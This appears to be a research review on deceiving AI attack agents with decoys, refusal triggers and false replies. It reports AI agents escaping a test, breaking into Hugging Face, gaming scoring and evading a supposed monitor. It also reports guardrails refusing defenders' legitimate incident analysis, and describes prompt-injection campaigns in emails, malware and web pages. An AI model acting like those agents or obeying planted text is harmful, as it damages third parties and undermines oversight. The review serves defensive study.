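| Look up relevant parts of the CHeaT paper | 78.1% | 8.8% |
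| Look up similar traps | 74.0% | 8.1% |
| Describe the traps in the agent's instructions | 1.0% | 94.1% |
| Train the model on examples | 10.7% | 49.2% |
| Take a majority vote of several detectors | 14.2% | 25.1% |

A warning in the agent's instructions stopped nearly all the traps but made the agent reject almost everything else. The majority vote was the best compromise. Even with the vote, an agent that meets ten traps has a 78% chance of falling for at least one, if each trap works independently of the others. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues conclude that an agent must either trust some false information or ignore much of what it needs to know.

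This is a good argument against a simple filter, but it is less convincing as a prediction. Falling for one trap does not always end an attack, as GPT-6 Astra showed, and an attacker may be able to tolerate wrongly rejecting a quarter of harmless items if the network has several ways in. A stronger model may also judge items better and so avoid much of the trade-off. GPT-4o was already old when Tracebit ran its October test. Tracebit has found more capable models harder to deceive and expects its research to end up in their training data.

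The fake tester's report is especially hard to counter, even for an intruder who knows about the tactic. An agent avoids the real targets if it believes the report. If its operator tells it to ignore all such warnings, it is more likely to touch the real decoys, which alert the defender. The intruder needs a way to tell true warnings from false ones, and the defender can change which ones are true.

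Refusal triggers seem to work best on the most capable models, while false information works best on weaker ones. In the July test, refusal triggers most reliably stopped Opus and Gemini, the most capable attackers. The weaker models include some that an intruder can download and strip of their guardrails. An intruder who gives up a leading commercial model to avoid refusal triggers may therefore become easier to stop with false information. Tracebit's October test can't confirm this because it left out every run that ended in a refusal.

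## Experiments with decoys, human comparisons and hardened controls

Ordinary decoys carry no instructions, so if models from rival companies all fall for them, the models share a weakness other than mistaking data for instructions. Decoys also fool people, so the important question is whether models fall for them more readily than people do, or for different reasons.

### The same questionnaire for people and models

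*Honeyquest for LLMs* (2026), by Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3.ai, compares the two groups. It reuses a questionnaire from *Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues, 2024). The questionnaire contains 174 short texts that an intruder might see while exploring a system, such as file lists or a web server's replies. Eighty are neutral, 23 contain signs of a real weakness and 71 contain a trap, such as a file called passwords.txt. Participants can mark any line as something to exploit or as a trap to avoid. They fall for a trap if they mark a planted line as something to exploit.

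Kahlhofer and colleagues tested 47 people: 12 hacking contest players and 35 security professionals, most of whom build security products. Prinos, Brush and Denton tested 21 models from ten providers and collected 10,962 answers, or three per model for each text. Horizon3.ai summarises the results in *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper for security managers.

| Share of answers | People | Models |
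|---|---|---|
| Fell for a trap | 37% | 78.5% |
| Marked a real weakness | 44% | 77.6% |

Every model fell for traps more often than the average person. The rates ranged from 61% for Kimi K2 Thinking to 92% for four models, three of them Anthropic's. This is good evidence of a shared tendency, but much of it may be a general tendency to attack, since the models also marked real weaknesses far more often than people did. People fell for traps 0.84 times as often as they marked real weaknesses. At the same ratio, the models would have fallen for about 65% of the traps. On this rough estimate, the general tendency to attack explains two-thirds of the gap between models and people.

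A better check would measure how often the models marked harmless lines. People marked something as exploitable in 44% of their answers to neutral texts, but the white paper gives no equivalent figure for models.

Horizon3.ai also advises defenders to make bait obvious. Models took conspicuous passwords and keys 83% to 100% of the time, whereas people, according to the white paper, recognise the same bait 46% to 66% of the time. The human figures appear to be a mistake, because in Kahlhofer and colleagues' results they are the shares of answers that *fell for* the bait, 46% for passwords.txt and 66% for a file containing a private key. People flagged passwords.txt as a trap 49% of the time and the private key file 22% of the time. Obvious bait therefore tempts people too, though less often than it tempts models.

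### Naming a trap and attacking it anyway

The models often noted in their reasoning that something looked like a trap, but then attacked it anyway 73.4% of the time and avoided it 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned a trap in 98% of cases and fell for 73%, while Llama 4 Maverick mentioned one in 10% and fell for 68%. Across the 21 models, the correlation between recognising traps and falling for them was only 0.08.

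Examples in the white paper suggest that some of this gap comes from how the researchers measured it. In one, Kimi K2.5 correctly labels two lines as decoys and then attacks a different line that was also a trap, so it missed a decoy rather than attacking one it had recognised. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 flags a very old version of the Apache web server as a possible decoy but judges it worth probing. Kahlhofer and colleagues had included that version as a sign of a real weakness, so the quoted reasoning is not about a trap, though Opus may have marked one elsewhere in the same text.

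A similar pattern appears in live attacks. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, put decoys on websites with real flaws and let agents attack them. ARTEX, an open-source framework running a DeepSeek model, reported a planted secret to its operator as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs. In five of those 30, it identified another item as a decoy in the same report. In one, it concluded from a failed login that a leaked administrator password was fake, yet still reported a secret key from the same file as real.

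Agents can learn to recognise some decoys from instructions alone. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran three models against the same decoy servers with two versions of the prompt. The models identified 19% of the decoys with the ordinary prompt and 97% with one that explained the known signs of a decoy. They wrongly flagged the real service only 0.7% of the time. The signs turned up about equally often under both prompts, so the models encountered the evidence with the ordinary prompt but often failed to interpret it correctly.

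This result favours attackers much more than Ayzenshteyn and colleagues' test did, in which describing the traps to an agent led it to reject 94% of harmless material. The difference is probably because Cordeiro and colleagues used three well-known open-source decoys with published flaws. An agent can look for a specific flaw without distrusting everything else, but this won't help it against a decoy that nobody has studied.

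### From marking a line to using a password

Participants could place as many exploit marks as they liked without a penalty or an alarm. Some told Kahlhofer and colleagues that they thought it better to mark too much than too little. In a real network, an agent has to spend time on each lead and may reveal itself by following one. hrbrmstr (2026), in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, adds that the models answered one fixed prompt in a single turn, without tools or memory. They could not open a suspicious file, test a password or change course after a failed login.

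Claude Opus 4.8 fell for 73% of the traps in the questionnaire, but in 80 defended runs by Roh and colleagues it never submitted a planted secret as the real one. Their instructions told it to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, which may partly explain the difference. The measures also differ, since an agent can open a decoy page without trusting the secret on it. Opening the page may be enough for the defender, because that alone triggers an alert.

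Other live tests do support the idea that agents touch decoys. In Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* (2026), ARTEX touched a canary in all 59 runs in live cloud accounts, usually within five minutes. An earlier Tracebit study found that, in 95.9% of the runs that ended in a compromise, canaries gave a warning before the attack succeeded. These results are more useful to a defender than the 78.5% figure because they show when the alarm went off during an attack.

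Horizon3.ai sells decoys for company networks, including the product announced in *Horizon3.ai Extends NodeZero® Platform with Active Directory Tripwires* (2025), and the white paper recommends planting such decoys everywhere. This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with the white paper's advice, especially where it goes beyond what a questionnaire can measure. The contrast between models and people is less suspect because researchers at an unrelated company designed the questions and collected the human answers.

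### False evidence about a real flaw

A defender can also hide the evidence that an attack has worked, without planting any bait. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ATOBench* on a practice website with deliberate flaws. They put a program between the site and the attacking agent. The site processed each request normally, but the program changed some of the replies before the agent saw them.

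The researchers tested five models on three flaws. For each combination they ran 15 pairs of tests, each pair having one test with honest replies and one with altered replies, for a total of 450 runs. An agent succeeded only if it found valid evidence of the flaw and reported it, and the record of the run supported its claim.

| Flaw | What the agent saw instead | Honest replies | Altered replies |
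|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | A failed login or an empty search, every time | 44.0% | 0% |
| One customer can read another's shopping basket | An empty basket that seemed to be the first customer's own, twice | 45.3% | 40.0% |
| The token issued at login contains a scrambled password | A token without the password, once | 84.0% | 58.7% |

The false replies about SQL injection defeated all five models. The agents kept trying, typically taking 14 more actions than with honest replies, though nine of the extra actions were repeats. In 19 of the 75 altered runs they tried a different approach, but this never produced the missing evidence. Doubling the time limit in a separate set of 18 pairs didn't help. One form of the attack would still have received an honest reply, so the evidence was available in principle.

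The other two deceptions soon stopped, and many agents recovered. With the shopping basket, successful runs fell only from 34 to 30, which could easily be chance. The models also differed more from one another. With the login token, GPT-5.5's success rate fell by 53.3 percentage points, while GLM-5.2's rose by 6.7, a difference of one run.

A person who saw nothing but failed logins might also conclude that the SQL injection attack didn't work, and ATOBench has no human comparison, so the result shouldn't be called gullibility. The study also measured whether agents could prove a flaw, which matters most to a company that uses them to test its own systems, because the company could wrongly conclude that it was safe. The method is of limited use as a defence, because a program that can recognise every successful attack of a certain kind could also block those attacks.

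### Do decoys draw agents away from real targets?

Defenders have traditionally hoped that decoys would distract intruders as well as expose them. Kahlhofer and colleagues tested this by showing people the same real weakness with and without a trap beside it. People marked the weakness in 87 of 216 cases without the trap and in 68 with it, a relative fall of 22%. The result came from only five kinds of trap, and only two of these had a clear effect on their own. AI models marked the weakness 9.9% more often with the trap, but this difference could be chance. Horizon3.ai concludes that decoys can catch AI attackers but won't reliably steer them away from real targets.

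In Tracebit's October test, a fake security report kept four models from their objectives in nearly every run. This seems to contradict the finding above, but the models had very different tasks in the two studies.

| | Questionnaire | Tracebit's October test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Mark lines in a short text | Attack a live cloud account for up to two hours |
| False material | An attractive extra line | A report that calls the real targets decoys |
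| Cost of trying everything | None | Time, and the risk of an alert |
| Measure | Whether the model marks the real weakness | Whether the agent reaches an objective |

Decoys had little chance to distract a model in the questionnaire, because the real weakness was plainly visible and marking one line didn't prevent the model from marking another. Decoys distract only when time or attention is limited. Suppose a network has one real target and nine decoys that look equally promising. An agent with time to try three of them has a 30% chance of reaching the real one, but with time to try all ten it is certain to succeed. People answering the questionnaire could also mark as many lines as they wanted, but their attention was presumably limited, which would explain why the decoys distracted them.

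*Perry* (2025), a system for testing decoys in simulated networks, gives some evidence that ordinary decoys can distract an agent in a larger search. An attacker running Claude 3.7 Sonnet directed about 90% of its commands at decoys. It stole data in two of ten runs without decoys and in none of 30 runs with them. The evidence that decoys wasted the agent's commands is convincing, but whether they protected the data is less certain because the agent rarely succeeded even without them. If decoys had made no difference, both successes would still have fallen in the ten runs without decoys about 6% of the time.

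The fake report in Tracebit's test cast doubt on the real target, which gave the agent a reason to leave it alone even with plenty of time left. An extra password only gives an agent something else to try. ATOBench's false replies about SQL injection also discredited the real opportunity and, like the fake report, worked on every model. Horizon3.ai's finding therefore applies to bait placed beside a visible weakness, and doesn't rule out diverting agents with false information about the weakness.

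One conflict remains, because the fake report can only work if agents avoid things they believe are traps, but the models in the questionnaire often attacked what they had just called a trap. The difference in consequences may also explain this, since marking a suspected trap in the questionnaire carried no penalty. A written report is also stronger evidence than a model's own passing suspicion. Testing the same models on both tasks would help resolve this, as would deducting points in the questionnaire for touching a trap.

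There is a similar disagreement about warnings. hrbrmstr points out that telling agents about possible decoys sharply reduced their success in Tracebit's earlier study, although the models in the questionnaire attacked traps that they had recognised. But every participant in the questionnaire was asked to look for traps, so there was no unwarned group to show the effect of a warning. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a result similar to Tracebit's in an experiment with 130 professional security testers. Those who knew that there might be decoys made less progress even when they couldn't identify them, so caution may slow down both people and agents.

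### What hardening achieves without decoys

Companies rarely install decoys without making other changes, such as closing a leak or blocking suspicious visitors. A comparison with an unprotected system would therefore overstate the effect of the decoys. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) separated their effect from that of the other changes. He built a small web service with protected records and one real weakness, a debugging page that revealed the key needed to export the records. An agent using a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters attacked each of three versions of the service 20 times.

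| Version | Debugging page | Records exported | Attacker cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | Reveals the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened | Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened with a decoy | Offers a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Without the middle row, the decoy would seem to have stopped every attack. If the defence had no effect, the chance of 20 matched pairs all differing in the same direction would be

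2 × (½)²⁰ ≈ 0.000002

so the protection was certainly real. But removing the page was enough to provide it. The decoy's contribution was to identify the attacker and trigger a 15-minute block, which the hardened version had no means of doing. In the remaining run, the agent tried an unrecognised key and ran out of turns.

The service had only one weakness, so once Ghifiardi had closed it, a decoy had nothing left to prevent. The result therefore doesn't show that decoys can never prevent an attack. Real networks usually have weaknesses that their owners don't know about, and a decoy is most valuable if it catches or distracts intruders before they find one. To test whether decoys can do this, an experiment would leave the same weakness open in both versions of the service and add decoys to only one. Tracebit's October test came close to this design, but it added new traps to an account that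 already had ordinary decoys.

Ghifiardi's first experiment also left the weakness open. In both setups with decoys, a model with 9.7 billion parameters read the real key and exported the records in six requests without touching a decoy. He concludes that decoys must be on the attacker's path instead of beside it. This is sensible advice, but each setup was run only once, and the agent had found an easy way in. By contrast, the agent in *Perry* seldom found the data it was looking for and spent most of its time on decoys.

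All of Ghifiardi's results come from one artificial service and two small models. In the main experiment, the instructions told the agent which pages to explore and how to export records, so the result of 19 out of 20 is a poor guide to how often an agent would find the bait by itself. There were no successes in the 20 runs with hardening, but the true success rate could still be as high as 16%.

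Roh and colleagues tested a stronger combination on more realistic targets. Their system sends visitors to an isolated copy of the website as soon as they take the bait or send a recognisable attack to a part of the site that looks vulnerable. Opus 4.8 broke into 26 of 40 real websites without this defence and 5 with it. ARTEX's total fell from 20 of 40 to none, although nine of its defended websites had no valid run. On 20 other websites, which were not used to design the defence, ARTEX's total fell from 15 to none. Many of its attacks still worked on the isolated copy.

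The researchers acknowledge that they didn't compare the defence with a system that detects attackers in the same way but simply blocks them. In ARTEX's 31 valid defended runs on the first set of websites, the defence identified ARTEX 17 times from an attack on a real part of the site and 14 times through fake pages and other bait. A conventional filter might have caught the attacks on real parts of the site without any decoys. The decoys therefore probably contributed something, but the fall from 20 break-ins to none can't show how much, or whether a copy protects a website better than an error message. A copy might keep the intruder occupied, whereas an error message reveals that the defender has noticed the attack.

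### When a legitimate agent takes the bait

The assumption that legitimate users won't touch a decoy is weaker if those users are also language models. In one of Ghifiardi's later tests, five attacking agents and one legitimate agent used the same service. The legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it used a fake key it found on the debugging page instead and lost its access. In another test with a larger model, the legitimate agent saw the bait and didn't use it.

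These were single runs with small models, so they are weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen. Even a low rate could matter, because most companies will have far more legitimate agents than intruders. Suppose there are 1,000 legitimate agents for every attacking one, and that 1% of legitimate agents and 95% of attacking ones use the bait. About ten legitimate agents would set off the alarm for every intruder, so roughly nine alerts in ten would be false.

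Roh and colleagues checked for false alarms using a program that followed the links on each website. Their system never flagged the program as an attacker in 117 runs. But a program that only follows links has no use for a password, so the test cannot show how a company's own AI assistant would behave.

The danger also depends on what the defender does next. A false alarm wastes some of the security staff's time if it only alerts them, but if the alarm automatically cuts off the agent, an intruder might try to plant text that sends a company's own assistants to the decoys to get them cut off. Ghifiardi recommends short, reversible measures such as his 15-minute block. These reduce the harm done to a confused assistant, but an intruder's agent can try again when the block ends unless someone investigates the alert.

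## Cases recorded outside the laboratory

Experimenters choose the model, the planted text and the number of attempts, and they see every failure. Outside the laboratory, people learn about an attack only if someone notices it and publishes an account. The fullest accounts so far describe an intrusion in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

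According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a group of AI agents broke in by uploading a dataset that ran code on one of the company's servers. The agents also stole credentials and spread through the company's internal network over a weekend. The company discovered the break-in through a language model that sorts its security alerts and picks out the important ones.

This is good evidence that a defensive model can help against a real attack. It does not test whether the model would resist planted text, because there is no sign that the intruders wrote any for it. They did try to get past automated checks run by conventional software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe agents that disguised stolen credentials so that a scanner would miss them, and others that looked for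 network addresses the company's filters would accept.

Detection also came too late to prevent serious damage. The agents first read files on a Hugging Face server at about 04:40 UTC on Saturday 11 July and were running commands there by about 16:00. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. Hugging Face shut them out on Monday. Its disclosure does not include the time of the first alert, but the company has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. That suggests at least part of the delay came after the model had raised an alert.

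### Guardrails that stopped the responders

Hugging Face then had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading models from commercial providers, which meant sending them large amounts of real attack commands and harmful code. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and ran it on the company's own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the data within the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later timeline in which the company credits open-weight models, GLM-5.2 in particular, with decoding most of the commands that the intruders had encrypted.

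Ordinary traces of an attack caused these refusals, and so had the same effect as Tracebit's planted triggers. Hugging Face doesn't name the models it tried, but it refers to several providers, so rival companies' products apparently failed in the same way. The later investigators, Wijk and Cotra of METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) and Greenblatt of Redwood Research (which studies AI safety), had a similar problem. When they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read records of the attack, filters for hacking content interfered until OpenAI switched them off, a step they call "crucial for our work".

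An intruder could cause such refusals on purpose by leaving forbidden content where a defender's model will read it. The security firm Socket has found strings that seem meant to do this, though this doesn't show that any model refused. A defender who switches models may still be vulnerable to different text. GLM-5.2 refused little of what Hugging Face needed, but in Tracebit's July test, planted text usually stopped the model from taking over an account, though a provider's filter may have contributed.

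Providers can also get round the problem by checking who the customer is, which the text alone doesn't reveal. By 21 July OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders fuller access to its models. This was eight days after the intrusion ended, too late to help with the first analysis. A company that wants such access in an emergency would need to arrange it beforehand. Hugging Face recommends that companies have a capable model ready to run on their own machines. That is easier for an AI company than for most others, and it depends on such models remaining legal. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported at the time that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models.

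### Different restrictions on each side

Hugging Face did not know which model the intruders were using. It suspected that they had either jailbroken a commercial model or run an open-weight one without restrictions, and it complained that guardrails had blocked its own staff while the attacker was not bound by any usage policy. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents behind the intrusion were its own. They had broken out of a test environment in which OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking requests and run them without the filters that its customers face.

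The two sides faced different restrictions because of how one company had set up a test. The incident is weak evidence of how easily criminals get round guardrails, although many early readers of the disclosure would reasonably have taken it as strong evidence.

About 95% of the agents ran an internal research model, and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public with filters. Wijk and colleagues think it likely that the filters would have blocked many of the agents' actions. OpenAI's technical report says that, in tests after the event, the agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level when they ran with the instructions and surrounding program from its commercial product. A second model, which reviews risky actions before an agent takes them, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI calls these results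 preliminary, and it has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments.

Unlike OpenAI's agents, a criminal could choose another model. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so an intruder can use it as easily as Hugging Face did. But intruders can pick and test a model before they attack, whereas responders may not discover that theirs refuses to help until they are already dealing with a break-in. Guardrails on commercial models can therefore put an unprepared defender at a disadvantage even if the guardrails work as intended.

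### How text influenced agents on both sides

OpenAI meant its agents to work separately, but they could all install software from a shared store called Artifactory. Some began leaving messages there in folder names. Any agent that listed the folders received the messages in a tool's output, which is also how an indirect injection reaches a model. Roughly 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack started soon joined it.

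Wijk and colleagues suggest that agents may have treated requests from other agents as instructions, and OpenAI lists the messages among the causes of the incident. But the agents also had their own motives. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An agent with an impossible task had a good reason to look for a way to cheat. When the investigators used a model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 appeared to want information about how their work would be scored, and only 25 were following an assignment. Nearly all the agents ran the same model, which OpenAI had trained to work in groups, so their behaviour can't show that agents from rival companies would react the same way.

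The board had no way to verify who had written a message. One agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action it had not intended. Several agents then began to sign their messages with cryptographic keys, but by 13 July they had signed only 429 of more than 63,000, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. One agent asked the others for consent before emailing the owner of a dataset, and dropped the plan when another objected. A defender who found the board could probably have posted orders that some agents would have obeyed, but nobody tried to steer the attack from outside.

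A false belief led the ExploitGym agents to attack a company that had nothing to do with the test. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the string that would prove they had solved a task, and OpenAI's scoring would have accepted it. But they had read the academic paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a model would also read their records to check for cheating. OpenAI ran no such check, yet hundreds of agents spent days trying to get round it, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how it worked. The defences that stopped agents in Tracebit's October test also relied on false beliefs, but those agents gave up or wasted time, whereas the ExploitGym agents had large budgets and kept going.

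The investigators also used GPT-5.6 Sol to do much of the reading, because they had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an intruding agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and had labelled it a diagnostic. Sol's summary didn't make clear that the label was deceptive. A second agent's review suggested that the summary might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

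The investigators did not catch Sol lying, though they doubt they would have noticed if it had. The intruding agents' written reasoning seems to have influenced the analysis, even though they had not written it to persuade an investigator. Like the false story that Choi and colleagues added to malicious files, it had this effect without giving the analyst any instructions. In this case, the same model also served both sides of the attack.

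### Hostile text in malware, emails and web pages

Other attackers have written text for defenders' models. In 2025 the security firm Check Point described malware that contained an instruction for any AI analyser to report that it had found nothing harmful. In July of that year, *Threat Spotlight* (2025), from the email security firm Barracuda, reported emails with hidden prompts for AI assistants. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports Barracuda's October findings about a more elaborate version that targets the recipient and the recipient's assistant at once. The person sees what looks like internal correspondence, with a locked attachment and its password. The assistant also receives hidden text, which could make it describe the message as legitimate or urgent.

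Criminals have aimed similar text at agents that browse the web and make payments. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found in July. In one, attackers hid instructions in a fake manual for a software library, directing coding agents to pay $3 for a licence supposedly needed to fix an error. In the other, a copy of a cryptocurrency site included hidden text that presented the copy as the authoritative version. The attackers had pushed both sites up the search results so that agents would find them.

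| Hostile text | Intended effect | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Malware, 2025 | An analyser reports nothing harmful | Failed on the models that Check Point tried |
| Phishing emails, October 2026 | An assistant presents the email as genuine or urgent | None reported |
| Fake software manual, July 2026 | A programming agent pays the attacker | Worked on 4 of 26 models in Zscaler's tests |
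| Fake cryptocurrency site, July 2026 | An agent treats the site as genuine | Worked on 2 models without a trusted reference, and on none with one |

Both of the positive results come from Zscaler's own agent in a closed test, so they show that the text can work, but not whether it ever took money from a real user. They also fit the pattern in the competitions. One text succeeded on models from at least two rival developers, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini, but failed on 22 of the 26 models. The two models that misjudged the cryptocurrency site, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not have the real site to compare it with. A person who had never seen the real site might have made the same mistake. Adding the real site corrected both models, so this failure was at least partly due to a lack of information.

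Even a successful attack using the October emails would be hard to interpret, because many people open such attachments without an assistant's encouragement. If an employee opened one, investigators would need to know whether the assistant's summary or the email itself had persuaded them. Barracuda also gave examples of hidden text in an invoice, meant to redirect a payment, and in a job application, meant to win a perfect score from a screening tool. Mascellino's account of these examples includes no case in which the text worked.

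Attackers have had more obvious success with text that contains no instructions. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), an AI-written summary of research by Barracuda, reports that over a million phishing emails got past filters because their senders had added hidden harmless text, which makes a message look more like ordinary mail. This is the largest recorded case, but it is one of the weakest pieces of evidence for a flaw peculiar to language models, because the emails got past conventional filters as well as those that use AI. The summary gives no figure for the emails that the filters caught.

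*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for injection, so they evidently expect it to become worthwhile. Such tools would make the method available to people who can't write the injected text themselves. Their existence is evidence that criminals are interested in injection, but not that they have succeeded with it, because criminals also buy and sell tools that don't work.

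The web pages are more relevant to Lohn's remark about the growing burden on defenders than to a contest between two security agents, because the programming agents Zscaler had in mind are ordinary tools with no defensive role. Companies have given them access to the web and to money.

### What stays out of the record

Failed injections are easy to miss. If an assistant ignores a hidden instruction, its user gets a normal summary and has no reason to look at the email's source code. Successful injections can be just as hard to notice. Participants in the Arena hid thousands of them from the agent's user, and victims of an equally well-hidden attack in real life would have nothing to report. Public cases therefore come mostly from companies that scan large amounts of email or web traffic for suspicious text. They can find the text without learning what any customer's agent did after reading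 it.

Security companies also decide what to publish. Barracuda did not say how widespread its October campaign was, so the emails could be a handful of experiments or a large operation. Security companies have a reason to publicise new threats, since they sell protection against them, and little reason to announce that an attack has disappeared. A company that lost money because its assistant followed a stranger's instructions may prefer to say nothing. It isn't clear whether over-reporting or under-reporting has the larger effect, so a growing number of reports could mean more attacks, more scanning or more interest in the subject.

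The Hugging Face case shows how easily the people responsible for even a large incident can fail to notice it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by ExploitGym agents, but the staff on call decided not to stop the test. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether it had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI began to suspect its own agents only on 20 July, after a separate alert. Staff had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its response. If Hugging Face had not detected the break-in and kept good records, the connection might have taken much longer to find.

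In July, both companies believed that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. In August, after reading the agents' reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that most were looking for information about the scoring. Nobody could have settled this from only the commands that reached Hugging Face's servers, because the same stolen file might serve either purpose.

Outside investigators see only what a company gives them. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could study and could remove confidential details from their report. They state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. OpenAI also gave them free access to its models, worth about $400,000. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards work, so the claim that its commercial protections would have stopped the attack rests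 mainly on the company's own tests. METR wants investigations of this kind to become normal. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks they should establish, including which models took part and which safeguards were active. Those two facts changed the meaning of the asymmetry that Hugging Face had described.

Researchers can avoid some of these gaps by planting harmless text themselves. In April 2026, Monperrus added one of three hidden instructions, chosen at random, to pages on a personal website (*Prompt Injection Experiment*, 2026). Each asked visiting agents to contact a particular address and give their name. Such a test can compare different texts under natural conditions, because the visiting agents are real and the instruction is chosen at random. But it can't count the agents that read an instruction and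 ignored it, unless they identify themselves in some other way.

### A decoy server for AI intruders

Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, used the same idea to look for AI intruders. They put a decoy server, or honeypot, on the open internet and let attackers log in remotely. Most visitors to such servers are simple programs that try common passwords on one machine after another. *LLM Honeypot Explainer*, from Palisade Research, where Reworr and Volkov work, describes how the server detects language models. The server's greeting, files and command output contain planted instructions, which a language model can understand and may obey. Simple programs can't understand them.

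People can also follow the planted text, so the server measures how quickly a visitor responds. A person needs time to read and type, whereas a model can answer almost at once. Dropzone AI, a security company, gives the time limit as 1.5 seconds, while a summary of the study in LLM Pentest Papers' *LLM Agent Honeypot* gives it as 1.7. A visitor that follows the planted text counts as a "potential" AI agent, and as a confirmed one if it also responds within the time limit.

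In about three months, the server recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential agents. The latest counts, on the undated dashboard of Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, are 16,629,593 attempts, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones. That is about one confirmed agent for every 5.5 million attempts. The share of intruders that use AI could be much higher than that, because a simple program can make thousands of attempts.

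The gap between 14 and three reflects the problem of false positives. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, the project's account of its findings, describes a visitor who followed the planted text but responded so slowly that it was probably a person. These mistakes matter because real agents are so rare that a few curious people could outnumber them. The timing check removes many of these mistakes, but a person using a script to send prepared commands could still pass it.

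The server probably misses more agents than it wrongly includes. It can only detect agents that obey its text, so one that recognises the trick looks like any other visitor. If the text works on one agent in ten, three confirmed agents would imply about 30 visits by agents. A model that reasons at length before acting may also exceed the timing check's limit and look like a person. As models become more resistant and spend longer reasoning, the number of confirmed agents could fall while the number of real ones rises. A careful intruder would also have little reason to attack a random server with nothing valuable on it.

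The three confirmed agents are still useful evidence because they show a target's owner changing the behaviour of agents trying to break in outside the laboratory. According to Dropzone AI, they connected from addresses in Hong Kong, Singapore and Poland, and may have belonged to researchers. There was nothing on the server to protect, so the fact that the agents followed the text doesn't show that it would have stopped a determined attack.

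Defenders may be able to recognise AI intruders by their behaviour, even if the intruders ignore instructions planted for them. Elastic, a security software company, lists signs that Hugging Face's responders noticed. The agents repeated actions that had already succeeded, followed skilful attacks with malformed commands, and searched for terms from the test they were trying to pass. But people and ordinary scripts also repeat themselves and make mistakes, and Elastic advises against blocking a visitor on these signs alone.

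## Tests of whether the weakness can be repaired

Criminals already write text for AI systems to read, so the balance between attack and defence depends partly on how long the weakness lasts and who can remove it first. Developers can filter what models read, train them to ignore planted instructions, or design the surrounding system so that a hijacked model can do little harm.

### Training models to ignore planted instructions

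Training requires a supply of working attacks. Developers usually get them from an automated attacker, a language model that writes injections, tries them on a target model and learns from the results. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, learned through self-play, in which attacking and defending models improve by competing with each other.

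Suppose the target is an email assistant and the user has asked for a summary of the inbox. In the simplest kind of training, which works by imitation, the developer records what the assistant does with a clean inbox, adds an injection to one of the messages, and trains the assistant to do the same as before. In reinforcement learning, the assistant attempts the task itself and receives a reward of

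u × (1 − a)

where u is 1 if it completes the user's task and a is 1 if it carries out the injected one. It earns the reward only by finishing the summary and ignoring the injection. An assistant that stops work whenever a message looks suspicious gets 0, exactly as if the attack had succeeded, so the reward gives it no hint about which mistake it made.

### More attacks, weaker defence

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more successful automated attacker provides better training material. It ran two published attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. Against a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, PISmith was only slightly ahead.

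The researchers trained both models on each collection, then attacked them on 40 other tasks with three methods absent from the training. The table shows the result of whichever method worked best, and the share of ordinary tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

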